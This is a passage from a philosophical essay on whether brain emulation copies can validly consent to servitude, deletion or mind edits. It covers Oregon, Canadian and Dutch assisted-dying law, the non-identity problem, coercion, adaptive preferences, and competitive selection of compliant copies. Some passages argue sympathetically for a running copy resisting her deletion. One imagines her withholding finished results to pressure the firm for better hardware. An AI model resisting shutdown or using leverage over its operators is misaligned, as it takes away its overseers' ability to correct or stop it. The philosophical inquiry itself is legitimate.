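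Assisted dying is the main exception, and the laws that allow it require checks that the patient still wants to die. In Oregon, a terminally ill patient has to ask for the drugs more than once and take them herself, and she may change her mind at any time. About a third of the patients who get a prescription never take the drugs. Some of them die of their illness first, but the figure shows that asking for the drugs does not settle whether a patient will take them.

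Canadian law normally requires a patient who has requested an assisted death to consent again immediately before the doctor provides it. Since 2021, some patients who expect to lose the capacity to decide have been able to waive this final consent in advance. The waiver lapses if the patient refuses or resists on the day, even by sounds or gestures.

Dutch courts, by contrast, cleared a doctor who in 2016 ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia. She had asked for this in writing while she was well, but when the time came she seemed to resist, and her relatives held her down. The courts held that she could no longer form a coherent wish about dying. This is the best precedent for enforcing an earlier agreement against someone who objects, but like the argument about Margo's directive, it does not cover a copy who can still judge for herself.

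A copy's objection should count even if, as a defender of the forgetting view might say, these laws are irrelevant because they concern real deaths. People may withdraw consent even when all they will lose is a memory. If a lightly sedated patient who can still make decisions tells the doctor to stop, the doctor should stop as soon as it is safe, even though the patient will not remember asking. How much an employer must spend to respect a copy's objection does depend on whether the forgetting view is right.

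### Ninety minutes into a two-hour copy

Suppose the firm now asks for consent, although Ana's contract does not require it. At 9:55 it asks a running emulation of Ana whether it may copy her, have the copy check the calculations for a bridge, and delete the copy at noon. She agrees. Hanson says that an emulation who starts a copy should be willing to take any of the resulting roles, and that each copy learns its role just after the split. At 10:00 one of the two learns that she will check the calculations. At 11:30, with three-quarters of the work done, she says she no longer agrees to be deleted.

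She might object to the deletion and still finish the work. If she also stops working, the firm can start another copy, which would finish at 1:30 instead of noon. At the earlier price of 80 dollars a day, the firm has wasted 5 dollars of running time. This is a small loss unless somebody needs the calculations urgently.

If a short-lived copy finishes her work at noon but wants to go on existing, the cost of running her depends on her speed. Hanson expects this cost to be roughly proportional to speed, down to at least a millionth of human speed.

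| What happens to her after noon | Cost per year | What she experiences in a year |
|---|---|---|
| She runs at human speed | 29,200 dollars | A year |
| She runs at a thousandth of human speed | About 29 dollars | About 9 hours |
| She runs at a millionth of human speed | About 3 cents | About 32 seconds |
| The firm archives her | Storage only | Nothing |

A fund of 584 dollars earning 5% interest would pay to run her at a thousandth of human speed forever. Running her for the task costs less than 7 dollars. If one copy in 100 withdrew, the right to retire at this speed would add about 6 dollars to the average cost of a task, nearly doubling it. If every copy withdrew, the firm would stop making them. Retirement at a millionth of human speed would need a fund of only 58 cents, but each hour she experienced would take 114 years. Hanson warns that a slow retiree can expect to live only as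 long as the civilisation around her stays stable.

The firm might prefer to let her withdraw only in the last minute, when the work is done. A minute is very little time to decide whether to die, especially for someone who has been concentrating on a bridge. It would be fairer to let her object at any point and have the objection take effect at noon. She could still threaten to withhold her results unless the firm paid for faster hardware, but the firm could prevent this by saving her work as she went.

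A second copy, started from the same template and given the same task, would probably object at about the same time, so the firm could shorten the task to 80 minutes. If asked then, the copy might sincerely agree to be deleted, but the firm would have good reason to think she would refuse ten minutes later.

Oregon's assisted-dying law normally requires 15 days between a patient's two spoken requests, to guard against passing wishes. A copy who lives for 80 minutes cannot wait that long, and the emulation who agreed at 9:55 cannot wait on her behalf, because the emulation is not the one who will be deleted. But before asking the emulation for another copy, the firm could at least show her a recording of what the first copy said at 11:30.

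## Does consent count when the alternative is never being run?

A copy who objects at 11:30 to her deletion at noon has already had 90 minutes of life that she would not otherwise have had. The firm could say that this leaves her nothing to complain about, because it would never have started her except on its own terms. The argument is stronger for a copy who lives for decades, does interesting work and is glad to exist:

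1. Without the contract, the firm would never have started her.
2. Her life is worth living.
3. So the contract has not made her worse off, because without it she would have had no life at all.
4. An act wrongs someone only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
5. The firm has therefore not wronged her.

This argument does not depend on Ana's signature. If it works, a firm that stole Ana's scan could use it to justify owning the copies, even though the theft wronged her. That is a reason to be suspicious of the argument, but it does not show which step is false.

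### Pufendorf on the children of slaves

Pufendorf used a similar argument to defend hereditary slavery in *The Whole Duty of Man According to the Law of Nature*. He argued that a slave's child had to work off the cost of its upkeep, and also that the child "had never been born" if the master had killed the captured parent, as the laws of war allowed. The child therefore owes its life to the master's restraint, much as Ana's copies owe theirs to the firm's investment.

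Ellerman reads the argument about upkeep as an attempt to find a contract even in slavery by birth. Pufendorf does imagine an infant's consent in his chapter on parents. He says that a newborn who could reason would see that it could not survive without its parents' care and would readily agree to their authority.

But Pufendorf evidently thought there were limits on what someone may do to a person they have given life. He gives parents only as much power as they need to bring the child up. They may not kill it, even though it came from their own bodies, because it is their equal and they can wrong it. A father who cannot feed his child may sell it into "some tolerable Servitude", but he keeps the right to buy it back. The children of slaves did nothing to deserve their position, so Pufendorf wants masters to treat them like permanent hired servants.

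His point about upkeep also applies poorly to a copy. She starts as a trained engineer who can work from her first minute, so she has no unproductive childhood to pay for.

### The slave child

The best-known modern version comes from the American philosopher Gregory Kavka, who asked in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) what we owe to people whose existence depends on our choices. In Kazez's retelling of his example in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), a couple who want a $50,000 yacht agree to conceive a child for a man who will keep him as a slave. Once they sign, they cannot back out. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The boy's life is much worse than a free one, but it is worth living, and he does not wish he had never been born.

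The boy cannot complain that the couple should have waited and had a free child, because that child would have been someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that after even a split-second's delay, a different sperm would probably have fertilized the egg. The non-identity problem arises because three plausible claims conflict: the couple did wrong by creating the boy, an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone, and creating him was not bad for anyone.

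Many philosophers reject the second claim and compare the total wellbeing in each outcome, whoever enjoys it. This explains why a couple who will have one child either way should have a free child rather than an enslaved one. But if the couple would otherwise have had no child, the boy's worthwhile life, the yacht and the master's gain all count in favour of the deal. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, list the slave child among the cases that this approach cannot solve. The difficulty is greater with software, because enough enslaved copies with barely worthwhile lives could have more total wellbeing than a few happy free ones. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

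A few philosophers accept that such creation can be permissible. David Boonin argues that someone who could create either a person with a very good life or a different person with a much worse one may create either, so long as both lives are worth living. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* (2022) replies that his argument would also permit creating the second person if her life were not worth living. This is a serious problem for anyone using Boonin's argument to defend the firm, since even his own conclusion covers only lives worth living.

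Kazez suggests three tests for any explanation of what the couple did wrong. It should not imply that parents must have the best-off child they can, that anyone must have children, or that enslaved Americans who had children before abolition did wrong.

### Charging someone for existing

Rendall (2011) sets out Kavka's two explanations in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*. The first is that the boy's life falls below a minimum everyone ought to have. This explanation seems to fail Kazez's third test, because the lives of enslaved Americans' children also fell below that minimum.

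Kavka's other explanation is that the couple misused their power to create. They did nothing to earn control over whether other people exist, and they used it to "extort" unfair terms. Rendall compares this to a rescuer who demands $10,000 to throw a drowning man a rope. The man is much better off if he pays, but the rescuer has still exploited him. This explanation easily passes the third test, because enslaved parents did not sell their children's freedom, as the couple did for a yacht.

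It may still seem odd that the couple is permitted to have no child but not to have this one, who prefers his life to nothing. Parfit answers that a duty can depend on an earlier choice. I may refuse to save a stranger's arms if it would require a great sacrifice, but if I help, I may not save one arm when I could as easily save both. The firm could object that freeing a copy is not as easy as keeping her enslaved, since it would lose the profit on her work. But that is a reason not to start her, and if the firm never starts her, nobody has lost anything.

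Kavka's explanation also needs a standard for how much a creator may take. Rendall suggests asking what would happen if children could choose among prospective parents. They would easily find some who did not want to sell them, because most parents want their children to do well. But every firm that might run Ana wants her labour, so a copy who could choose among them might find only bad terms. Rendall mentions a related objection from the philosopher Ruth Sample, that we cannot use a market standard to criticise a practice that everyone follows.

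Parfit criticised Kavka's explanation for not covering people who bury nuclear waste, since they harm future generations without using them. Kazez describes a similar case in which parents conceive while visiting a state that enslaves everyone born there when they turn 18. The parents don't profit from the child, but they still seem to act wrongly if they could have waited until they got home. Kavka's explanation is therefore incomplete, but these cases don't help the firm, which starts its copies in order to use them.

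### Rights that a good life does not cancel

James Woodward, another American philosopher, rejects the fourth step of the firm's argument. In his example, an airline keeps a man off a flight out of prejudice, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saves his life but still violates his rights. Similarly, a slave has a right to freedom even if his life is worth living.

One reply is that the slave would waive this right. Rendall quotes Jeff McMahan's suggestion that a person's later gladness that his parents conceived him might count as a retroactive waiver. Hurley and Weinberg answer that being glad afterwards is not consent and shows only that he is better off existing, despite the wrong. A copy of Ana may be delighted to be alive and still want to leave, and her delight cannot waive the rights of another copy who hates the work.

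A better objection is that the airline could have respected the passenger's right, whereas the couple could not have created this boy and kept him free. If they could not give him both life and liberty, it is less clear that they violated his right by giving him life. Kavka's case is so difficult because the contract is irrevocable.

Ana's firm does not have this excuse. It could start the same template on the same computer at the same moment and let the copy go free. The free copy would not be a different person, as a child conceived from a different sperm and egg would be. The only obstacle is that the firm does not want to run her on those terms.

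The non-identity problem is also a much better defense for the couple than for the master. Once the boy exists, the master can free him at any time without ending his existence. Each day the master refuses, he makes the boy worse off than he would be if freed. The firm acts as both the couple and the master, so even if its argument excuses starting the copy, it does not excuse keeping her enslaved.

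### Harm without a comparison

Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman accept that the couple harmed the boy, but hold that someone can be harmed without being made worse off than he would have been. On Harman's view, an act harms someone if it causes a bad state such as pain, injury or early death, even if he would not have existed without it. Shiffrin thinks of harm as a serious conflict between a person's will and the conditions of his life, and slavery fits that description well.

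Shiffrin also argues that a benefit does not always justify a harm. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to save him from something worse. But if a rich man drops gold bars from a plane as gifts and one breaks somebody's arm, the gold does not excuse him, even if its value far outweighs the injury. On this view, existence is more like the gold than the rescue, since nobody is in danger before they exist.

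Kazez imagines a similar case in which she skips her medicine and becomes both wildly fun and wildly nasty to her children, so that they have one more minute of fun than of misery. The extra minute would hardly justify skipping the medicine. A reader of her blog replies that if a life is worth living, its good parts already outweigh its bad ones, so the parents cannot count the bad ones against it again. Kazez can answer that we do not normally let people impose great suffering just because slightly more pleasure comes with it.

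But every life contains pain, so these views may count ordinary parents as harming their children. Shiffrin accepts that having children is morally risky and that parents may owe compensation for harms they could not avoid. Harman can excuse most parents by saying that the goods of life outweigh its harms unless the parents could have created someone else with similar goods and less harm. This explains why the couple should have had a free child instead, but it is less helpful when a couple's only alternative is to have no child.

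Harman's account also barely applies to a slave who never suffers. If a kindly owner runs a copy in comfort for 60 years and she never asks to leave, it is hard to find a bad state of the kind Harman lists. Shiffrin's account may not apply either until the copy wants something her owner forbids. Woodward's idea of a right better explains why the owner still has too much power over her.

### Emma and the choice not to create her

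Bradley and Saad apply these ideas to Emma, who in their story is created by a company called OpenMind. Getting her to think coherently takes the equivalent of several million years of brain activity. The company then tests her by making her believe that she has escaped, and when she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It trains her out of unwanted thoughts by repeatedly making her feel stress or fear when she has them. This part of the process lasts about 10 million years of her own time, but just under two calendar years. OpenMind then sells her services.

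OpenMind might say that Emma's life is good on balance and that the only realistic alternative was not to create her, since safety required the tests. It could also give her large amounts of pleasure to compensate for her suffering. Bradley and Saad have three answers.

- *It probably would not happen.* A farmer can give a cow a happy life before killing it, but most people buy cheaper meat from animals that had no such life. Customers might do the same with cheap digital labour.
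- *Benefits do not generally erase wrongs.* Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel, who says that he could not justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise.
- *One person's pleasure cannot compensate another.* OpenMind creates and destroys many versions of Emma during the tests, and those versions gain nothing from the happiness of the one it finally releases.

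The first answer is a forecast, and an unusually generous company could prove it wrong. The second does not fully answer the objection, because Schwitzgebel could have supported the pay rise without throwing the punch, while OpenMind says it could not have created Emma safely without the tests. The refused passenger is a closer comparison, because the airline's wrong also saved him.

The third answer is the most damaging to OpenMind, and it also applies to Ana's firm. If 900 copies have good lives and 100 are miserable, the firm cannot defend its treatment of the 100 by pointing to the average.

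Bradley and Saad also explain why OpenMind is not like an ordinary parent. It creates Emma to use her, and it can foresee that it will inflict harms on her that are not mainly for her benefit. As a company, it also has no life of its own that raising a child could enrich. Bradley and Saad do not conclude that nobody should ever have children.

### Is "agree or we delete you" a threat?

Nobody has yet asked the copy for her consent. The firm might ask as soon as she starts running, and threaten to delete her if she refuses. It may describe this as the same choice as before, between running on its terms and not running at all.

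But before the firm starts a copy, there is nobody to threaten. The firm can ask Ana, who would lose only her fee by refusing. The copy doesn't yet exist, so the claim that the copy would have accepted the terms describes an imaginary bargain. Even Emma, who existed during her training, could not have agreed beforehand to the process that made her able to agree.

Once a copy is running, she can consent, but she also has something to lose. Whether the firm is threatening her depends on what we compare its proposal with. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Nozick says roughly that a threat would leave someone worse off than the normal and expected course of events, while an offer would leave her better off. "Expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. In his example, a master who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some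 task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the master ought to act, which is not to beat him at all. Nozick suggests that when the two standards differ, we should use the one the slave would prefer.

The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer relies on the moral standard more consistently in his book *Coercion* (1987). On his account, a proposal coerces someone if it threatens to make her worse off than she has a right to be and leaves her no reasonable choice but to accept. Suppose a man in a boat tells a drowning swimmer that he will rescue her for 10,000 dollars. If he has a duty to rescue her anyway, he is threatening to break it. Otherwise, he is making an offer, though perhaps a greedy one.

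The table applies this to a copy whom the firm has already started.

| What the firm owes her | "Sign or we delete you" | "Sign or we pause and archive you" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Offer | Offer |
| To preserve her stored state | Threat | Offer |
| To keep her running | Threat | Threat |

The firm put her on its computer knowing that she would depend on it, so it cannot claim to owe her nothing just because it owns the computer. Parents likewise cannot refuse to feed a young child on the grounds that the food is theirs and the child is free to leave. Pufendorf, despite his respect for masters, considered supporting one's children a duty.

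A copy is an adult, so the firm may not owe her support for as long as a parent owes it to a child. But if she has even a right to have her state preserved, which would require only storage, the demand is a threat. A right to keep running would take more resources, though not many more if the firm ran her slowly.

If she has no such right, her agreement may be voluntary in Wertheimer's sense, but the deal can still exploit her. Rendall reports Wertheimer's example of a doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation. The patient agrees and gains more than the doctor does, but the price is unfair.

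The firm cannot use her signature to prove it owed her nothing, because whether it got the signature by threatening her depends on what it owed her.

An operator that schedules every copy for deletion after an hour, then offers more time to those who sign a slavery contract, is generous only by the standard of its own usual practice. Setting that practice in advance does not entitle it to demand servitude in return for more time. Likewise, parents who decided before conceiving a child to stop feeding her at the age of ten could not then call her dinner an offer and demand a lifetime's work in return.

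## Does consent count when the mind was edited to give it?

A firm that controls a copy's mind can get her signature without threatening to delete her, by editing her so that she wants to sign. Her consent may then be sincere. But people's wants also adapt to their circumstances without any editing, and philosophers have long argued about how much such wants should count.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by fitting their wants to poor options. The fox's wants change without his noticing, unlike those of a monk who chooses to give up wine. They change only because the grapes are out of reach, so they are poor evidence of what is good for him. Elster distinguished this from learning, since a fox who has tasted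 the grapes and disliked them would still dislike them if they came within reach.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a woman who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The men earned more and could move on to better-paid tasks, but the women could not, and she seemed to accept this as normal. Nussbaum concludes that we cannot judge what people are owed by how content they are, because deprivation can make people content. She would instead ask what they are able to do, such as move about freely or have some control over their lives. By that standard, a copy owned by a firm is badly off even if it is content.

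Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders are too quick to decide that deprived people do not know what they want. A woman who eats last and least may know that she is hungry but think peace with her husband's family matters more. Khader would treat such a preference as a reason to talk to her and improve her options, not to overrule her.

This warning applies to a copy who would rather work for the firm than face deletion. Her judgement may be sound. The best way to learn more is to offer her other hardware to run on and see whether she leaves.

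But an edited copy might turn down the other hardware because the firm has changed what she wants. Mill treats a worker's staying in a job he is free to leave as evidence that it suits him. The edit undermines that evidence, since it could make her stay for a thousand years even if she were free to leave every morning.

### Four ways to get a willing worker

A firm can find a willing worker, train one, edit one or design one from nothing.

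If a firm *finds* a willing engineer, perhaps after a hundred others have refused, her agreement carries its ordinary weight because the firm has not edited her mind. The search is less innocent if the firm makes a thousand slightly different versions of one engineer, keeps the most docile and deletes the rest, because it ends up with much the same worker as an edit would produce.

*Training* changes a worker's mind through experiences that the worker may notice and resist, but it can still be brutal. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) cites the babies in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who get electric shocks after seeing flowers so that they will grow up to be servants with no love of nature.

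*Editing* changes a mind directly, without giving it any reason or experience to respond to.

Creating willing servants is easiest to defend when the firm designs a worker from nothing, because there is no earlier mind for it to overrule.

### The Person-o-Matic

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. One button makes someone who loves sculpture or mathematics. Another makes someone whose greatest pleasure is other people's happiness, and a third makes someone who gets great joy from freshly washed and folded laundry. Petersen argues that pushing even the third button may be permissible.

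Petersen's main argument compares the Person-o-Matic with evolution. Suppose natural selection had produced people who were born wanting above all to help others. It would be odd to call them unfree, or to say that giving birth to one was wrong. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of such a person. If the duplicate were less free than the original, a person's freedom would depend on where she came from even when nothing else about her was different, which Petersen finds hard to accept.

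He also uses the non-identity problem: a different button would have made somebody else, so pushing this one cannot harm the launderer.

Petersen (2007) limits his defence in *The ethics of robot servitude*. He thinks the launderer must be able to reflect on her love of laundry and perhaps reason her way out of it, as Gandhi could reason his way out of eating. If she did, it would be wrong to make her continue. Petersen also doubts that anyone can own a person, so the family that paid for her could not stop her from leaving. He would not allow a button for people who crave tasks that are dangerous to them, which presumably excludes a copy made to look forward to her own deletion. He admits that he cannot always shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy" about the idea.

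Ana's contract lets the firm own the copies and gives them no right to withdraw, so Petersen would have to reject the contract even if his argument about the launderer succeeds.

### Sun Probe and its critics

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reply to Petersen with the example of Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to want to fly into the Sun. It wakes in orbit, immediately begins a three-day dive, adjusts its instruments as its theories change, and dies in ecstasy while sending back its last findings. Sun Probe knows its makers designed it to want this, and is delighted.

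A second spacecraft, Second Probe, ends up with almost the same mind but has a childhood first. Robot parents raise it and send it to school, and after considering other values and careers it becomes a solar scientist and chooses the same dive. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more autonomous because it had a chance to want something else. They therefore accept that two nearly identical minds can differ in freedom because of their pasts, which Petersen finds hard to believe.

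They propose two rules for anyone who designs a mind with the moral status of a human being. The mind should appreciate its own worth, and it should have the time and opportunity to explore other values and perhaps change its own. One of their examples, borrowed from the novelist Douglas Adams, is a talking cow that is eager to be eaten. The cow breaks the first rule because it values its life less than a diner's meal. Sun Probe may not break that rule, since a passionate scientist might reasonably die for such discoveries, but it breaks the second because it has had no chance to explore other values.

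In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that a lack of self-respect is bad however it arose. He imagines you looking in a mirror at a train full of passengers who all deserve respect, and then recognising one of them as yourself. It would be strange to decide that this passenger alone does not deserve respect. He concedes that the argument will not persuade a classical utilitarian, who would see a great deal of pleasure and very little suffering in a world full of delighted slaves.

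Bales objects that making willing servants impairs their autonomy, which he describes broadly as governing oneself. The servants hardest to object to would be happy, free to leave and never required to do anything immoral, and would have wanted to serve since they first existed. Bales thinks their makers would still have impaired their autonomy in two ways.

One is through what the servants want. A servant who vacuums because somebody wants a clean room, and cooks because somebody wants dinner, has no aims independent of other people's. Bales compares her to a wife, described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who lets her husband's preferences decide her clothes, her guests and her sex life. The other is through why they want it, which is that their makers wanted to use them.

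Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relationships, a view some philosophers dispute. He also considers whether autonomy matters to humans only because of something peculiar to our psychology or culture, but he doubts it.

A firm could avoid his first objection by making a worker who thinks highly of herself and loves checking bridge calculations for their own sake, rather than one who wants to please the firm. His second objection would remain, because the firm chose what she loves for its own profit. Parents may likewise push a child towards the piano because they hope to live off her concerts, but the child can grow up to hate the piano.

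The history of a choice affects what we can learn from it, whether or not it affects how free the choice is. Second Probe could have decided against the dive, so its agreement is some evidence that the dive is worth dying for. Sun Probe would have agreed even to a pointless mission, as long as its makers had built it to want that mission.

### Is an edited template a new design?

Petersen defends only servants designed from scratch. He calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires she would have rejected beforehand. This limit seems to protect Ana's copies, since each starts with the memories and values of a grown woman.

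The firm could try to get around it by editing the template before starting the copy. Nobody is running while the template is a stored file, and the copy loves taking orders from the moment she wakes up. The firm could say that she is as new as the launderer and that it has overruled nobody.

This reply has some force if each copy is a new person. But it fails if the copy continues Ana's mind, because the firm has then changed an existing person while she was not running. Similarly, a surgeon who alters an anaesthetised patient's character has not created a new person just because the patient was unconscious.

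Bales describes a similar case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean hypnotises a relaxed graduate student, who is thriving in her own way, to give her the same attitude to work as an industrious classmate. The two students are now much alike, but it is natural to say that only the classmate is autonomous. The edited copy is more like the hypnotised student than like Sun Probe, because the copy, too, once wanted other things.

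### Four tests on one copy

Suppose the firm starts a copy of Ana without editing her. After a month of bridge calculations, she asks to leave. That night the firm pauses her, saves her state and makes two small edits. Finishing a task now gives her more satisfaction, and thinking about leaving bores her. The next morning she says she wants to stay. The firm tells her what it has done, and she says she is glad and signs a consent form.

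There are at least four ways to test whether her consent counts.

**Does she endorse the preference on reflection?** In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have wants about their own wants. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to lose the craving, whereas a willing addict is happy to have the craving. On Frankfurt's view, a desire is more fully a person's own if she wants it to guide what she does.

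The edited copy passes Frankfurt's test because she likes being someone who enjoys her work. If the firm had changed only her enjoyment, she might have been ashamed of it and failed, but the firm could then have edited out the shame. Frankfurt could not object to this second edit, because he held that it does not matter how a person came to identify with a desire. So the more thoroughly a firm edits a copy, the more likely she is to pass his test.

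**Does she accept how the preference arose?** The American philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to that process. Her ability to reflect on the process must also be unimpaired. The edited copy's preference fails this test because she had just asked to leave and would have resisted the edit if she had been awake.

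In later work, Christman asks instead whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on its history. The copy might pass this test, since she knows the history and does not mind it. But the firm has made thoughts of leaving bore her, which interferes with the reflection the test requires. If the firm had only increased her satisfaction, it would be harder to say why her answer should not count. People can reasonably welcome a change they did not choose, as a man might if a blow to the head cured his stage fright.

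**Would the unedited mind approve?** Someone could restart the state the firm saved that night, show her a recording of the edited copy at work, and ask whether she agrees to become like that. She would probably refuse, because from her point of view she asked to leave only a few hours ago. Bostrom and Shulman propose this kind of check, in which earlier saved states could veto later changes.

The advantage of this test is that the firm has not altered the person who judges. But she sees the edited life only from the outside, and her own judgement may be poor. Someone with severe depression might refuse a treatment she would later be grateful for.

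**Does the preference survive if the edit is reversed?** Suppose the firm undoes both edits after another month but leaves the copy her memories. She now has her original values and remembers living with the edited ones. She may be horrified, or she may say that the work bored her at first because she was bad at it, and that she would now like to stay. In the second case, her experience supports the preference without the edit, as it does for the fox who has tasted the grapes.

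This test is more informative than the other three, but it might be impossible to reverse the edit cleanly. A month of artificial enjoyment could leave habits and happy memories that bias her answer. She might also miss the extra satisfaction as an addict misses a drug, so she should have time to recover before anyone asks her.

The table compares her with a second copy, who had severe depression and refused treatment. The firm edited the depression away without her consent, and she is now grateful.

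| Test | Copy edited to stay | Copy edited out of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the preference on reflection | Passes | Passes |
| Would not have resisted the edit | Fails | Fails |
| Accepts the edit afterwards | Passes only if her reflection is unimpaired | Passes |
| Unedited mind approves | Fails | Fails |
| Preference survives reversal | Unknown until somebody tries it | Probably passes, if she remembers feeling well |

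The unedited mind rejects both edits and the edited mind endorses both on reflection, so neither test distinguishes the cure from the manipulation. A reversal test might. But even if an edited copy passed it, the firm would learn only that the edit had turned out to suit her. The firm edited her on a night when she had asked to leave, and it could not have known then how she would answer a month later.

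### Ana's agreement to later edits

The firm might say that it did not need to ask the copy, because Ana's contract allows it to edit her.

Bradley and Saad raise three difficulties with using consent to justify reshaping a mind. The consent has to come before the process that engineers it, it has to be informed, and it has to last while the mind is changing. They also think we need much better evidence of consent to something that would normally harm a person and mainly benefits others. Doctors, for example, check consent more carefully before taking a kidney for a stranger than before giving routine treatment.

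Ana signed the clause before the firm edited anyone, which seems to deal with the first difficulty if the copies are Ana. Her consent was still not informed, because she agreed to whatever edits the firm might one day want. A patient can agree to have her appendix removed, but a form that let a surgeon remove anything he liked at any time would not protect the surgeon. If the copies are new people, the clause does not help, because the firm never asked for their consent.

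Ana's consent did not last either, because her copy withdrew it by asking to leave. Petersen condemns changing a person against the will she had before the change. Here, that person is the copy on the evening of the edit, not Ana in her lawyer's office months earlier.

A narrower agreement could be valid. Bostrom and Shulman list benefits of being able to modify a mind, including breaking unwanted habits and keeping promises that might otherwise lapse. Suppose a copy is afraid of heights but wants to inspect bridges in a virtual world. She asks the firm to remove the fear, confirms her request just before the edit, and can have the edit reversed. Like the woman with bipolar disorder who arranges her own admission to hospital, she is asking for help with something she wants to do.

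The right to reverse an edit protects an uploaded person only if she is still willing to use it after the edit. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may fail to foresee the drawbacks of changing their motives, and then be unwilling to undo the change because their new motives lead them to keep it. A copy whom a firm has made loyal may not want to become less loyal. Someone else would therefore need the power to order the reversal.

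### What the edited copy's approval is worth

The firm might concede that Ana's agreement was not enough, but say that the edited copy has since approved the edit herself. Suppose that staying would suit only 100 of 1,000 unedited copies. When the firm asks them all to stay, 90 of those 100 say yes, and 90 of the other 900 say yes by mistake. A yes from an unedited copy therefore raises the probability that staying suits her from 10% to 50%.

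Now suppose the firm first edits all 1,000 copies so that 99% will say yes, whether or not staying suited them before the edit. Then 99 of the 100 whom staying suited say yes, as do 891 of the 900 whom it didn't. Staying still suited 10% of those who say yes, the same share as among all 1,000, so a copy's approval is no evidence that staying suited her.

The firm could answer that the edit has made staying suit all of them. This may be true, and a copy's approval is some evidence that she is now content. But the firm would profit just as much from an edit that only made her say she was content. Bradley and Saad point out that the company that makes Emma has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, but not to prevent suffering itself. For a similar reason, Bostrom and Shulman advise against making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to have been made.

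The copy's approval would be better evidence if the firm had left her able to disapprove. For example, it could change how much she enjoys the work but not how she thinks about leaving, and then let an outsider ask her. If some copies with the same edit still left, the agreement of those who stayed would be informative.

Asking the copy for consent before every edit would not always protect her. The firm could make 100 small edits and get her informed agreement to each, but from the second edit onwards it would be asking someone it had already changed. She might regret none of the edits and still become someone she would have refused to become before the first one.

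The firm could guard against this by showing the original copy the result of all 100 edits. But the firm would first have to make those edits to another copy, who would have to agree to them without seeing the result.

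## Would such contracts spread under competition?

If a firm can find one person who is already compliant, it can copy her instead of editing a worker into compliance. A few human workers who would sign anything make little difference because each can fill only one job, but copies of one such person could staff an industry. Competition might therefore spread contracts like Ana's even if nearly everybody would refuse to sign one.

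### Copying whoever agrees

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence* (pp. 167–168), imagines an economy in which software minds do most of the work and competition has driven wages down to subsistence, where a free worker may consume no more than a slave. He then supposes that something, such as favourable regulation, keeps free workers' pay above that level. Investors would still profit most from workers willing to take less, so they would copy the most compliant ones. With enough selection, and perhaps changes to the code, they might get workers who chose to give any surplus pay back to their owners. The wages would then return to the owner even if the worker had full legal rights.

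One objection is that emulations would have ordinary human desires and would not behave like this. Bostrom replies that methods for shaping motives would presumably be mature by then, and that investors could achieve much of the same effect just by selecting from existing human characters. The second reply is stronger because it does not depend on anyone learning to redesign a mind.

In the online discussion *Superintelligence 18*, one participant calls it fanciful to select for people who would donate everything to an employer, and adds that people on low wages would have little to donate. For this participant, the important question is whether people would agree to create copies who will earn very little. Another replies that it would be easy to find people who consent to being copied with almost no assurances about what happens to the copy, since egoists who do not identify with their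 copies would agree, and there are probably many of them today.

But an egoist's copies would be egoists too. Someone who does not mind what happens to a thousand copies of himself would be easy to recruit, but each copy would care about his own fate and would work for the firm only as long as it suited him. The worker Bostrom describes would be more useful to an owner but much harder to find.

A third participant doubts that such workers exist, because evolution selects strongly against giving one's labour away to strangers. The reply is that the employer might be the worker's own clan of copies, so working for it would be close to helping relatives. Shulman (2010) develops this idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, where a superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some members might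 be willing to do so because they agree with Parfit that what matters in survival continues in a similar copy, and others might be willing to die for the group as a soldier is for her country. Shulman argues that such groups would be much more productive, partly because they could start every short task from a copy saved at peak alertness. Once wages covered only the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid all the others for hardware.

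The reading group also discusses how a willingness to be copied could spread without any employer selecting for it. Suppose that all emulations copy themselves once a year, and that 1% of them also make one extra copy every ten years. If copies keep the habits of their originals, the 1% group grows by 5% a year relative to the rest and outnumbers them after about 94 years. If both intervals were measured in days instead of years, it would take about 94 days.

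The workers in Bostrom's argument have not signed a self-sale contract. They are free to leave and do not want to, so an employer would gain nothing by forbidding them to leave. Such a contract benefits an employer only if the worker's right to quit would otherwise leave the employer worse off.

### One waiver among a hundred

Suppose that 100 people are equally good at checking bridge calculations and that there are 100 jobs. A worker who never quits produces output worth 100 dollars a day. Ninety-nine of them insist on a right to quit, and some leave in the middle of a task, so the employer loses 2% of their output and gets an average of 98 dollars a day from each. The remaining person waives the right, and the employer gets the full 100 dollars.

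If all 100 workers are human, the one who waives her rights may get a slightly better wage, but she can fill only one job. The other 99 keep theirs because nobody else is available to replace them.

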